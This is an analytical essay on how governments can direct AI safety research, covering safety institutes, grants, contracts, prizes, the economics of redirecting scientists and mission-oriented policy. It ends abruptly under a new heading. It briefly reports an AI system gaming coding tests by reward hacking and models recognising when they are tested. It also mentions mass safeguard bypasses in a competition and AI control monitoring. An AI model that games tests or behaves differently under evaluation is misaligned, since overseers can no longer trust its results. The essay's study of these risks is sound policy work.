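# Government-directed AI safety research: when a state can set the direction

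## What it means for a government to direct AI safety research

Government-directed AI safety research is technical work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) for which a state has chosen the problems. Companies and a few non-profit groups ran the early tests for dangerous AI capabilities, which began to grow into a field in late 2022 and early 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces government involvement to Britain, which announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and soon afterwards turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023, the month of the British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Japan set one up the following February.

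Each of these three institutes sat inside government, relied on technical staff, worked only on the safety of advanced AI and had no power to regulate anyone. Araujo and colleagues sort their work into research, standards and cooperation with companies and other governments. All three kinds of work drew on evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Critics complained that the institutes neglected issues such as fairness and innovation, duplicated the work of existing standards bodies and were rather close to the companies whose products they tested.

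Both older institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, when the government gave it a stronger focus on security risks (techUK, 2025). It tests advanced models and pays outside researchers. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate British agency, funds high-risk research and has a programme called Safeguarded AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious research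 by outside teams for the US military, and its AI Forge programme invites universities to work on AI problems that the government has listed.

### What AI safety research covers

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and stay correctable, and on measuring whether they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a similar scope. It covers research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and it excludes policy research.

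Alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that looked for weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems. Its developers wanted working code but had in effect trained it to seek a good score. Alignment researchers look for training methods that remove this difference between what developers intend and what training rewards. Scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have, so most alignment research deals with behaviour.

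Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. When a model makes a false statement, researchers can sometimes tell from its internal activity whether it represents the statement as true or false, and so distinguish a mistake from something closer to a lie. It is unclear how often such methods work better than simpler ones that look only at inputs and outputs.

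Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions or when someone is trying to make it fail. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Researchers respond by training models against known attacks. The safeguards now take much more work to break, but they can still be broken.

Evaluation is measurement. In an uplift study, for example, some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without, and the difference shows how much the system helps. Developers have used such studies to test how much AI helps people plan biological attacks. One problem with evaluation is that some models now notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not think its tests could give reliable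 evidence about the model's alignment.

People disagree about what counts as AI safety research, which matters to anyone spending public money on it. A method that lets people supervise a very capable system also lets a company build a more capable one. Bengio and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for work that invokes safety but has no net benefit for it. A government that chooses safety problems therefore has to judge for itself which proposals count as safety research, rather than leave that to the applicants.

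### Two meanings of verification

The word "verification" has two meanings in this field, and the same document sometimes uses both.

System verification means showing, by proof or test, that a system has a stated property. Engineers distinguish it from validation, which means checking that the system was the right one to build. For example, they could verify a sandbox, a sealed computing environment in which an AI agent runs, by proving mathematically that no program inside it can write to files outside. They could also test it with thousands of escape attempts, though this would give evidence rather than a guarantee. Proofs can cover the code around a model, but Bengio and colleagues do not consider current methods practical for giving strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable models themselves.

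Compliance verification is checking that a company or state is keeping a rule or agreement about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets states deploy a powerful model widely only after evaluating its risks to international security and finding them manageable. A verifier would need to know whether the tests took place, whether they covered the model that the state then deployed, and whether an undeclared model also existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations.

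System verification and compliance verification overlap in places. Baker and colleagues split the task into checking the uses of computing power that a party has declared and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The first includes testing whether a declared model has the properties the rule requires, which is system verification inside a compliance regime. Searching for a hidden data centre does not involve testing a model's properties, and might rely on whistleblowers or national intelligence. A state could have excellent proofs about every model it has been shown and still miss a hidden one. Baker and colleagues set aside the question of whether a rule that everyone demonstrably follows makes anyone safer.

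Each kind needs research, and much of the technology for checking compliance either does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. The skills also differ, because checking compliance requires knowledge of chip design and the security of physical devices as well as machine learning.

### Directing, funding, regulating and doing

Directing research means deciding which problems researchers work on, not how much to spend. Take the difficulty just mentioned, that models can detect when they are being tested. A government directs research when it picks this problem ahead of others and arranges for people to work on it. If it gives universities another £10 million and lets them choose their projects, it is funding research, and some of the money may reach this problem. If it orders developers to test their models before release, it is regulating. If officials with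 the right training run the experiments themselves, the government is doing the research.

A single measure often does several of these things. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. This gives the companies a reason to pay for better evaluation methods, even though no official has chosen a research project. But the measures are poor substitutes for one another. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a statute may create a duty but leave how it works to later rules, a strategy may allocate resources without giving anyone an enforceable right, and detailed guidance may carry no penalty for ignoring it. A government can therefore regulate strictly without having a research agenda, or plan research carefully and have no means of making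 developers use the results.

Direction can also be weaker or stronger. The weakest form is a published list of problems that researchers are free to ignore. The AI Security Institute wants to go further by breaking alignment into smaller problems, mapping them, and then steering money and effort towards them.

### The instruments and the control they give

A state that wants to direct research can use any of the following, and most programmes combine two or three.

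| Instrument | What the state decides | What it leaves to others | Control over direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own laboratory | Problem, method, staff and when to stop | Very little | Highest, within the limits of the staff it can hire |
| Milestone contract | Problem, and the interim results that release each payment | The route between milestones | High throughout |
| Targeted grant | Topic, and which proposals win | Method, and usually any change of plan | Moderate before the award, low after it |
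| Prize | The result that wins | Who competes, and how | High over the goal, none over the method |
| Procurement | What a product must do before the state will buy it | Whether and how the supplier does research | Indirect, and greater where the state is a large customer |
| Access to computing power and models | Who may run experiments, and on what terms | The question, unless the terms fix it | High only where researchers have no other source |

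Under the U.S. Code (2021), a federal agency uses a grant when it does not expect "substantial involvement" in the work, and a cooperative agreement when it does. The two are otherwise much the same, according to OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a guide from the US Energy Department. Both differ from a contract, which the government uses to buy something for its own use. A comparison by Colorado State University lists the sponsor's involvement in the scope of the work as "none" for a grant, "little to substantial" for a cooperative agreement and "substantial" for a contract.

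"None" is a little misleading for targeted grants, because the funder directs the research earlier, when it writes the call and picks the winners. UK AISI's main grant fund shows how loose or tight this direction can be. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives soft direction, since it lists questions by discipline but also invites proposals on other problems that bear on the risks from misaligned systems. The institute can be more closely involved through *The Alignment Project*, which offers computing credits and help from its own alignment team in shaping a project and carrying it out. Grants in 2025 ran from £50,000 to £1 million, with over £27 million going to more than 60 projects in the first round. A researcher who talks to the funder's experts every few weeks is probably getting more direction than is written in the grant agreement.

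The evidence on whether closer government control produces better research comes from other fields. *Public Contracting for Private Innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2018) compared US government grants to private firms with cooperative agreements, which give officials closer control. It found that cooperative agreements yielded more patents, after adjusting for officials' non-random choice between the two. Over the 12 years of data, officials were more likely to choose cooperative agreements for early-stage projects and where government scientists nearby had the relevant expertise. This suggests that closer control is worth having when the people exercising it understand the work. However, patents are a doubtful measure of AI safety research, because a useful result may be a free testing tool or the discovery that a popular method fails.

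The main difficulty with prizes is stating the goal. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, a framework for American policymakers, starts by asking whether the policymaker can describe the work, can say what would count as a successful solution, and can identify the most capable people to do it. A prize requires a firm yes only to the second question. It suits a challenge like "break this safeguard within a week" far better than "make advanced AI safe", for which no judge could say who had won.

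Procurement influences research indirectly. If a government refuses to buy AI systems that lack some safety property, suppliers have a reason to find out how to provide it. But no new research takes place if they meet the requirement with existing methods or decide that the sale is not worth the trouble.

Access to computing power and models is the tool for directing research that is most specific to AI. University groups often cannot afford the computing power for experiments on large models, and they cannot study an unreleased model without its owner's permission. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) promises university teams access to both computing power and models at the frontier. A state can buy the computing power, but the models belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable ones. By the time CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it had completed more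 than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. All of this access was voluntary. When access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it, whether the state uses the access itself or passes it on to researchers.

### Capacity and autonomy

Choosing an instrument does not ensure that a government can use it. Three terms help to describe what else it needs.

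State capacity is the ability of a government as a whole to carry out what it decides. Bureaucratic capacity, one part of this, is the staff, skills, money, equipment and continuity an agency needs to do its job. For AI policy, Prabhakar and colleagues mention people who can test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, suitable technical infrastructure, and funding that continues after the initial strategy is published. Policy autonomy is an agency's ability to form and pursue its own technical judgement despite pressure from politicians or industry.

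A hypothetical Office for Model Testing tests whether new AI models help people make biological weapons and commissions research into better tests. It has 150 scientists, a large computing cluster and a budget fixed for ten years. But the minister's advisers choose which models it examines and rewrite its findings before publication. The office has plenty of bureaucratic capacity but hardly any autonomy. It would have similarly little autonomy if the minister didn't interfere but a developer made clear that an unwelcome finding would end the office's access to its models.

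In a different version of this example, the law gives the director a fixed term and the right to publish without anyone's approval, but the office has only four scientists and no computers. The scientists can read a developer's test report and say publicly that the evidence is too weak, and nobody can stop them. They cannot rerun the tests themselves or properly supervise 40 research contracts. This office has autonomy but very little capacity. Autonomy still requires some capacity, because if the four scientists left, nobody would remain to form a judgement that the law could protect.

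An office with both scientists and a guarantee of independence can still fail if other parts of the state lack capacity. For example, it might pick a good problem and order the computers, then wait four years for another department to approve the electricity connection. Hiring more scientists or strengthening the guarantee of independence would not solve that problem.

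## The argument for public direction, and whether money moves researchers

The argument for letting a state choose AI safety problems has four premises:

1. Companies and universities do too little of some kinds of safety research.
2. A government can tell which kinds.
3. Public money can move researchers to them.
4. The resulting work adds to what private funders would have paid for, instead of replacing it.

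All four assumptions have to hold. If officials cannot find the gaps, they would do better to hand out money and let researchers choose their own subjects. If researchers take the money but keep their old subjects, the state has only renamed their work. If every publicly funded project leads a company to drop a similar one, the total amount of research stays the same. The argument also assumes that developers will adopt the results.

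### Whether private research leaves gaps

Economists expect private funders to underfund research because they capture only part of its benefit. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, cites an estimate that research and development returns about 60% to society but only 15% to the company that pays. Safety research has a further problem, because much of the harm it prevents would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that a company's incentive to prevent misuse could therefore be tiny compared with the risk to the public. It estimated that technical work on misuse and misalignment made up about 2% of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year.

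This is a reason to expect a gap, but a government needs to know where it is. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) was an early attempt to answer that question, and it concentrated on interpretability. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of its much older model GPT-2, and had found good explanations for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. Hammond blamed such gaps in understanding on researchers' lack of access to models and computing power, and thought that no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model that performed worse but was easier to understand. He wanted the US government to pay for such models as part of one central project, and also for research that he considered too risky for a private company, such as deliberately training models to behave badly.

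Kraprayoon (2025) gives a more specific list in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists. Kraprayoon accepts that companies will fix failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service, and that they must make their products secure to sell to regulated industries, but expects them to neglect three other areas. Basic research on why models develop unexpected abilities is expensive and earns little in the short term. Protecting AI systems from attack by foreign states takes years, and each company may wait for someone else to start. When many AI agents interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is liable, so no company has a strong reason to prevent it.

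Universities would be the natural place for this work, but they have been losing people to industry. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) report in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022.

Geoffrey Irving objects to the lack of variety in companies' safety research, not to the amount. At the end of 2023 he left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, where he became chief scientist. At the time, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about was easier to do inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls this "a bad take". Some experiments do need a developer's largest training runs or full access to its newest model's internals, and people who work at a company can easily come to think these experiments matter most. Irving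 also points to shared tastes and some groupthink, and concludes that company safety work covers "a fairly narrow space of available strategies". Nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough, so he wants many independent groups to try others.

Irving has worked both in companies and in government, which makes his testimony valuable, though he is starting a non-profit of the kind he recommends and doesn't say how many strategies companies have missed. His best example is AI control, the study of how to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. When UK AISI began work on it, no developer had such defences in place, so the institute's researchers had to build simulated ones to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this type. A public body therefore worked on the problem before companies had acted on it, although the companies might have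 acted anyway. The example also supports the case for independent research, which a state could support without choosing the problems. Irving credits some of UK AISI's good work to its place in government and some to its being an independent group of talented people.

One objection to public direction is that companies already do a lot of safety research. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column. These figures are not very reliable, because Olson did not define a safety job. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis from January 2026, counted publications instead and found that OpenAI's share of safety research was higher than its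 reputation suggested and was rising.

A small percentage does not by itself show that too little safety research is being done, because nobody knows what the right percentage would be. A group of 373 people with daily access to the newest models is also large compared with the roughly 60 projects in the first round of Britain's Alignment Project. The argument that there is too little research is much stronger for particular subjects that no company has a reason to fund than for safety research as a whole.

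### Whether officials can find the gaps

Unlike companies, officials do not need a product at the end. They can also look across several companies, whereas each company sees mainly its own work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, does something similar. Its staff look for "portfolio gaps", areas where it has no active grants, and invite proposals on them. This requires officials to know what is missing, which is easier than knowing what will succeed. Looking for gaps does not keep politics out. Myers notes in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* that Congress regularly asks the NIH for research on particular diseases, partly in response to lobbying by patients' groups. NIH staff often widen these requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, they included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for work on many dangerous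 pathogens.

In AI, however, Kraprayoon says that much of the expertise is in universities, start-ups and leading AI companies rather than government laboratories. Hammond wanted the companies and independent safety groups to have significant influence over his project's priorities, so that it would not duplicate or displace their work. This can give officials access to outside expertise, but the programme exists because companies neglect some safety research, and those same companies would help decide which research that is.

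Even experts struggle to predict which research will matter. The Institute for Progress points out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading AI models, came out of Google's efforts to improve its search results, and that the chips used to train those models descend from hardware for video games. A committee choosing important AI research in 2005 would have had little reason to pick either. Taufer and colleagues argue that governments should fund a broad range of basic AI research because no one can predict the next breakthrough. Their argument supports public funding but weighs against concentrating it on a few problems.

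US Air Force competitions for small firms also provide direct evidence on how narrowly officials should choose. Traditionally, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted in detail, for example a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Sabrina Howell and three other economists compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that winning an open competition made firms more likely to attract venture capital and to see the military adopt their technology, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either.

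Part of the difference arose because the open competitions drew younger firms with less experience of defence contracts. But openness still helped among firms that entered both kinds of competition, and winners of conventional awards produced more innovation when the topic was vaguer. This is a good reason for a safety programme to name a problem and let applicants choose the method, but a weaker reason to let them choose the problem too. The Air Force wanted products that firms could also sell to private customers. A safety programme exists partly to fund research that has no such customers, and researchers who can propose anything may propose work that a company would have funded.

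### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The best evidence on whether officials can use money to fill a real gap in research comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of medical researchers. Most NIH grants go to scientists who choose their own subjects, but the agency also issues requests for applications, each with roughly $2–3 million set aside for a narrow topic. Myers examined how far from their usual work scientists would move for this money.

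He first measured distance. An algorithm compared the text of each request with the scientist's earlier publications and gave a high similarity score when both often used the same rare terms. He then looked at who applied, using about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request. Applications were very rare, at roughly one for every 1,800 pairings. In simplified form, his model of the decision to apply is:

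*chance of applying = F(s) + G(p) + δn + other factors*

Here *s* is the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work, *p* is the money on offer, and *n* is the number of rivals the scientist expects. The effect of rivals, δ, is negative. Myers included it because larger sums attract more rivals, and ignoring them would make money look less attractive than it is. Scientists cannot observe *n* before they apply, so he predicted each other scientist's chance of applying and added these up. The price of changing subject is the increase in *p* that keeps the chance of applying the same when *s* falls by a given amount.

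Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their past work. Myers shows how small this step is with the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that team, the step is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that scientists would expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, far more than any common NIH grant. Similarity to the request mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

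Suppose a government has $40 million a year for AI safety grants, about the cost of a fellowship and grant programme that Kraprayoon proposes. An earlier version of Myers's study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), valued the fourfold increase at an extra $1 million a year, which implies about $333,000 a year for the ordinary grant and $1.33 million for the larger one. If the same amounts applied to AI safety, the government could support 120 people who already work on its chosen problem, or 30 who have to move one standard deviation to reach it.

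With a 30% change, a year's budget would pay for ten grants of $4 million. That number is optimistic, because $4 million is what scientists must expect before they apply. If they weigh a grant by their chance of getting it, and that chance is one in two, each grant has to be worth $8 million and the budget would redirect only five people. The Alignment Project's largest grants in 2025 were £1 million, so on these figures it would mostly attract people whose work was already close to its problems.

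Targeted grants can still be worth the money. Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the cost of moving them. He also compared proposals of equal quality, some of which won only because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget, and found that winners published more and on subjects closer to the agency's request. The effect faded after four or five years, which might be long enough for an urgent problem but would be too short for a government trying to build a permanent field.

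AI researchers may be cheaper to redirect than medical researchers. Myers mentions laboratory instruments that cost over $100,000 each, whereas a mathematician or programmer who turns to AI safety leaves less equipment behind. But NIH applicants were mostly choosing between public grants, while an AI researcher may be comparing a grant with a job at a company. Liu and colleagues cite press reports from 2025 that Meta offered some researchers packages worth $100 million. No grant programme can match that, though very few people receive such offers. It probably makes sense to concentrate on students and people in neighbouring fields, since Myers's prices are for scientists who already have an established subject. He did not estimate the cost of influencing people who have yet to choose one.

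### Whether public money adds to private research

Economists say that public research "crowds out" private research when companies do less as a result, and "crowds in" private research when they do more. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, explain how either could happen. Crowding out is likely when the government and companies compete for something scarce, such as specialised engineers. The government then hires people whom companies would have hired, and total research does not grow. Crowding in can happen when the state pays for a laboratory that also makes private projects worthwhile, when discoveries spread between firms, or when firms could not borrow enough to do the work themselves.

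It is hard to tell which of these happens because governments often support industries that are already growing. Moretti and colleagues addressed this by using defence spending, which rises and falls with events such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of September 11. An increase in a country's defence spending also affects aerospace far more than textiles. They used these differences to predict public R&D in 26 industries across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and did a similar analysis of French firms. A 10% increase in public R&D led to a 5–6% increase in private R&D. In American aerospace in 2002, they estimate that $3.0 billion of defence R&D produced another $1.9 billion of private R&D.

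This is good evidence that public research money does not usually replace private money, but AI safety could be an exception. Experienced safety researchers are the kind of scarce specialists Moretti and colleagues have in mind. If a new public institute hires ten people from a developer's alignment team, it adds nothing at first, except perhaps the greater variety that Irving wants. The total amount of safety research grows only as more people enter the field. Another limitation is that Moretti and colleagues measured the amount of research, and companies that respond to a safety programme by spending more on AI might spend it all on making models more capable.

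*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied firms that applied to the US energy department for small research grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition before they knew how many would win, so firms just above and just below the cutoff should have been very similar. Winning an early grant of up to $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier version of the paper (Howell, 2014). Larger follow-up grants of up to $1 million achieved much less per dollar. The size of the effect on patents is less certain. The US National Academies summarise it as an increase of at least 30%, weighting patents by how often later patents cite them, while *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) puts it at about 250%.

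Young firms short of cash benefited most. Among larger firms that won many awards, public money seems to have replaced private investment, according to Howell's NBER summary. If AI safety is similar, a grant to a new research group will add more than the same grant to a frontier developer. But Howell's slides for the National Academies show a larger effect on venture capital for hardware firms than for software firms, and most AI safety work is closer to software. Venture capital is also a poor measure of success for research that nobody expects to sell. And Howell could not tell whether the winners' new investors would otherwise have backed other energy firms, so total private funding might not have grown.

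Medical research gives evidence on a whole field. The NIH's reviewers score proposals by scientific subject, but its institutes fund them by disease, so equally good proposals can have different chances of funding. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million from the NIH led to 2.3 more patents by private firms. They found little sign of crowding out, according to an NBER summary. However, Myers (2024) points out in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science* that about half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had funded. Patients benefit whichever disease a grant was meant for, but a government funding AI safety would not want half the benefit to go to capabilities, as it might with better ways of supervising a model.

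Who pays for research can also affect who can use the results. In another study in Howell's NBER summary, she and her colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding. These researchers published less and became about twice as likely to be inventors on a patent, partly because companies replaced some of the money and often kept control of what they had paid for. So even if a public grant only replaced a company's grant, it might make a safety method available to every developer.

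Only Liu and colleagues studied AI policy itself. They used patents filed in 42 countries between 2006 and 2019 to compare inventors in countries that had adopted national AI policies with inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one. After a policy began, the share of novel patents, those with no close match filed in the same year, rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11% above the average. The number of AI patents per inventor kept growing, but fell by around 9% relative to the other countries. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a move towards riskier work. Novel patents were more likely than others to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited.

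This is mildly encouraging for anyone who shares Irving's worry, because it suggests that governments can get AI researchers to try less familiar ideas. But the policies promoted AI in general and ranged from research grants to computing centres, so we can't infer from them whether a state can move people to a particular safety problem. The data also exclude any method that nobody patented. The timing may apply better to safety research. Output began to recover about three years after a policy started, so a government that judged its programme after two years would have seen mostly the fall. The most cited patents were not clearly above their expected level until the eighth year.

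## Mission-oriented policy: what it is and which problems suit it

In mission-oriented policy, a government states a goal, sets a deadline, and organises research and often other measures, such as regulation, around meeting it. This is more specific than the national AI policies that Liu and colleagues studied, which promoted the technology in general. Mission-oriented policy became popular in the late 2010s. According to the OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*, 241 missions were active in September 2025, many of them on climate change.

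People use the word "mission" for two different things, which explains some of the disagreement about whether missions work. In the older sense, a state agency pays for a technology it wants for itself, such as a missile or a spacecraft. In the newer sense, a government tries to get a whole society to deal with a problem such as climate change, and research is only part of the effort.

### From Ergas to Mazzucato

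The older sense of "mission-oriented" comes from defence and space research. Henry Ergas, in *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987), contrasted it with what he called diffusion-oriented policy. He compared seven industrial countries and classed the United States, Britain and France as mission-oriented. Their officials decided centrally which complex systems the state needed, concentrated on a handful of technologies such as aerospace and nuclear energy, and gave most of the money to a few large firms. Defence took 54% of American government spending on research and development in 1981, compared with 9% in Germany. The governments of Germany, Switzerland and Sweden mainly tried to spread technical ability throughout industry, using apprenticeships, industrial standards and joint research by firms. Japan combined the two approaches.

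Ergas asked whether the big programmes had produced what they promised, on time and within budget, and whether they had met any commercial aims. No country did extremely well. Programmes tended to succeed when the agency had enough expertise, money and freedom to run them, and when suppliers faced penalties for failure and could try competing designs. British agencies did badly because they divided work among a "club" of favoured suppliers and were reluctant to end failing projects. French agencies were more expert and had more authority, but after a success they often looked for new missions in fields they did not understand, which Ergas called the "Frankenstein" effect.

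Ergas also found that the results spread fairly quickly in the United States, because many firms and universities took part and engineers often changed jobs. In France, and even more so in Britain, they mostly stayed in the industry that had produced them. Even American defence research had limited direct use elsewhere. Ergas cites an estimate that only 12% of the money spent in 1974 generated technology that went straight to clearly civilian uses. He concluded that the main problem for technology policy is getting people to use new ideas, more than producing them.

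The newer sense of "mission" owes most to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who advised the European Commission on the subject. The OECD's *Framing missions to set them on the right course* lists the five criteria she proposed in 2018. A mission should:

1. be bold and inspiring, and matter to many people;
2. set a clear direction, with a measurable target and a date;
3. be ambitious but realistic;
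4. encourage innovation across disciplines, industries and types of organisation;
5. involve several solutions that develop from the bottom up.

Mazzucato's missions leave much more to the people who take part than a government order for a particular missile by 1965 would have. Such an order would have set a target and a date, but it would hardly have invited bottom-up solutions. Mazzucato's missions also depend on many people outside government choosing to use the results.

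### Apollo and the Manhattan Project as templates

Politicians who propose a mission usually mention the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion in the dollars of the time. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, and Apollo achieved it in July 1969, at a total cost of about $25 billion.

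Both programmes worked towards a technical result that anyone could recognise, and both had only one customer, the government that paid for them. No one else had to want the bomb or the lunar lander, and the government did not have to make them cheap or easy to use.

By the 2000s, scientists and politicians were calling for an Apollo or Manhattan Project to stop climate change. In *Technology policy and global warming*, an essay for the British foundation Nesta that also appeared as a journal article in 2010, Mowery, Nelson and Martin agreed that governments should pay for new energy technology but thought these were the wrong programmes to copy. Clean energy helps only if power companies, farmers and drivers all over the world adopt it. Most of them already own something that works, and early versions of a new product usually compare badly with it, since they may be unreliable and nobody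 knows their running costs yet. New products improve as people use them, so slow adoption also slows their improvement. The Moon landing put few firms out of business, but clean energy threatens established industries, which can be expected to resist it.

Foray, Mowery and Nelson extended the argument to other social challenges in 2012. In a passage quoted in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024), they point out that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each aimed at a particular technological capability and ended once they achieved it. Work on climate change has no such end point, because energy technologies will need to keep improving for decades.

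Mowery and colleagues recommended studying less famous programmes. American agricultural research, for example, came with an extension service, whose staff visited farmers to explain new methods and help adopt them. In computing, the US military paid for research and then bought the early products at high prices. It also required suppliers to share production methods with a second firm, so that no single company controlled an important component. In both cases the government supported demand for new technology as well as its supply.

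### Who would use AI safety research

AI safety falls somewhere between the Moon landing and climate change. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a government has far fewer people to persuade than it does with clean energy. But these companies are private and compete with one another, and they need not use a safety method just because a government paid for it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Governments run many of their own evaluations, so UK AISI or CAISI can use a better test as soon as it exists, if companies give them access to the models. Governments are also the main customers for research into compliance verification, although companies might have to accept new devices in their data centres. The problem is much greater for alignment, because a new training method does no good until a developer trains a model with it.

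Samuel Hammond, for example, has proposed that the US government pay for models that perform worse but are easier to understand. This would fill a gap in research, but customers could keep buying models that perform better. The work would also have to continue after a first success, because a method that makes this year's models safe may fail on next year's.

Being the only customer for research does not help a government that doesn't know what research to commission. In 1971 the Rothschild Report recommended that British ministries commission research as customers, and the government moved a substantial part of the Medical Research Council's budget to the health department. But the department lacked the expertise to design research projects. In 1981, as Mowery and colleagues recount, the government abandoned the arrangement for medical research and gave the council back its responsibility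 for basic work.

Where developers are the users, demand could come from four places.

The simplest is the developers' own need. A company that sells AI agents loses customers if they delete the wrong files, so it will want methods that prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic deployed monitoring systems after UK AISI had started to study AI control, which suggests that companies sometimes adopt such defences without a legal order. But developers feel little need for work on the neglected problems that Kraprayoon lists, so a government that funds only what they are eager to use will miss those problems.

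Governments can also create demand through procurement. This worked in early computing because the US military dominated the market for semiconductors. Today's frontier developers have large private markets, so most governments have less influence over them than the Pentagon had over chipmakers in the 1950s. Governments have more influence in defence and intelligence, where there are few other buyers. Mowery and colleagues suggest holding competitions for government contracts and then running the winning technologies long enough to learn about their safety and operation. A government could do this with AI agents in its own offices, for example by buying from the supplier whose monitoring system catches the most harmful actions in a test.

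The US government paid for the early use of computer networks as well as their invention. French and British researchers had built prototypes by the early 1970s, but the US government funded a larger network that connected many different kinds of institution. Mowery and colleagues think this helped the American network develop faster, because users found new applications and improved it. Paying for early use of safety methods might help in a similar way, since some faults, such as a monitor that raises too many false alarms, may only become obvious in daily use.

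Regulation creates demand more directly, as the EU's rule on evaluations does. But a regulator can't sensibly require a method that doesn't exist yet, and companies have little reason to develop an expensive one until a rule requires it. Public research can solve this problem by producing a method good enough for regulators to include in a rule. Research can also make rules easier to follow. American farmers, for example, found the combination of agricultural research and extension especially valuable when they had to adapt to new environmental regulations.

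Liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause, is the closest equivalent to the carbon price that Mowery and colleagues favour. Both make a company bear costs that would otherwise fall on other people, and let it choose the cheapest way to reduce them. But for liability to work, courts have to trace the harm to a particular company, and that company must be able to pay. Liability would therefore probably do more to encourage research on fraud or faulty medical advice than on a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

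Mowery and colleagues insist that research programmes cannot substitute for policies of this kind. If that is also true of AI safety, a government that funds alignment research without giving developers a new reason to use the results is relying on their goodwill, or on happening to find methods that also improve their products.

### Which problems the OECD thinks suit a mission

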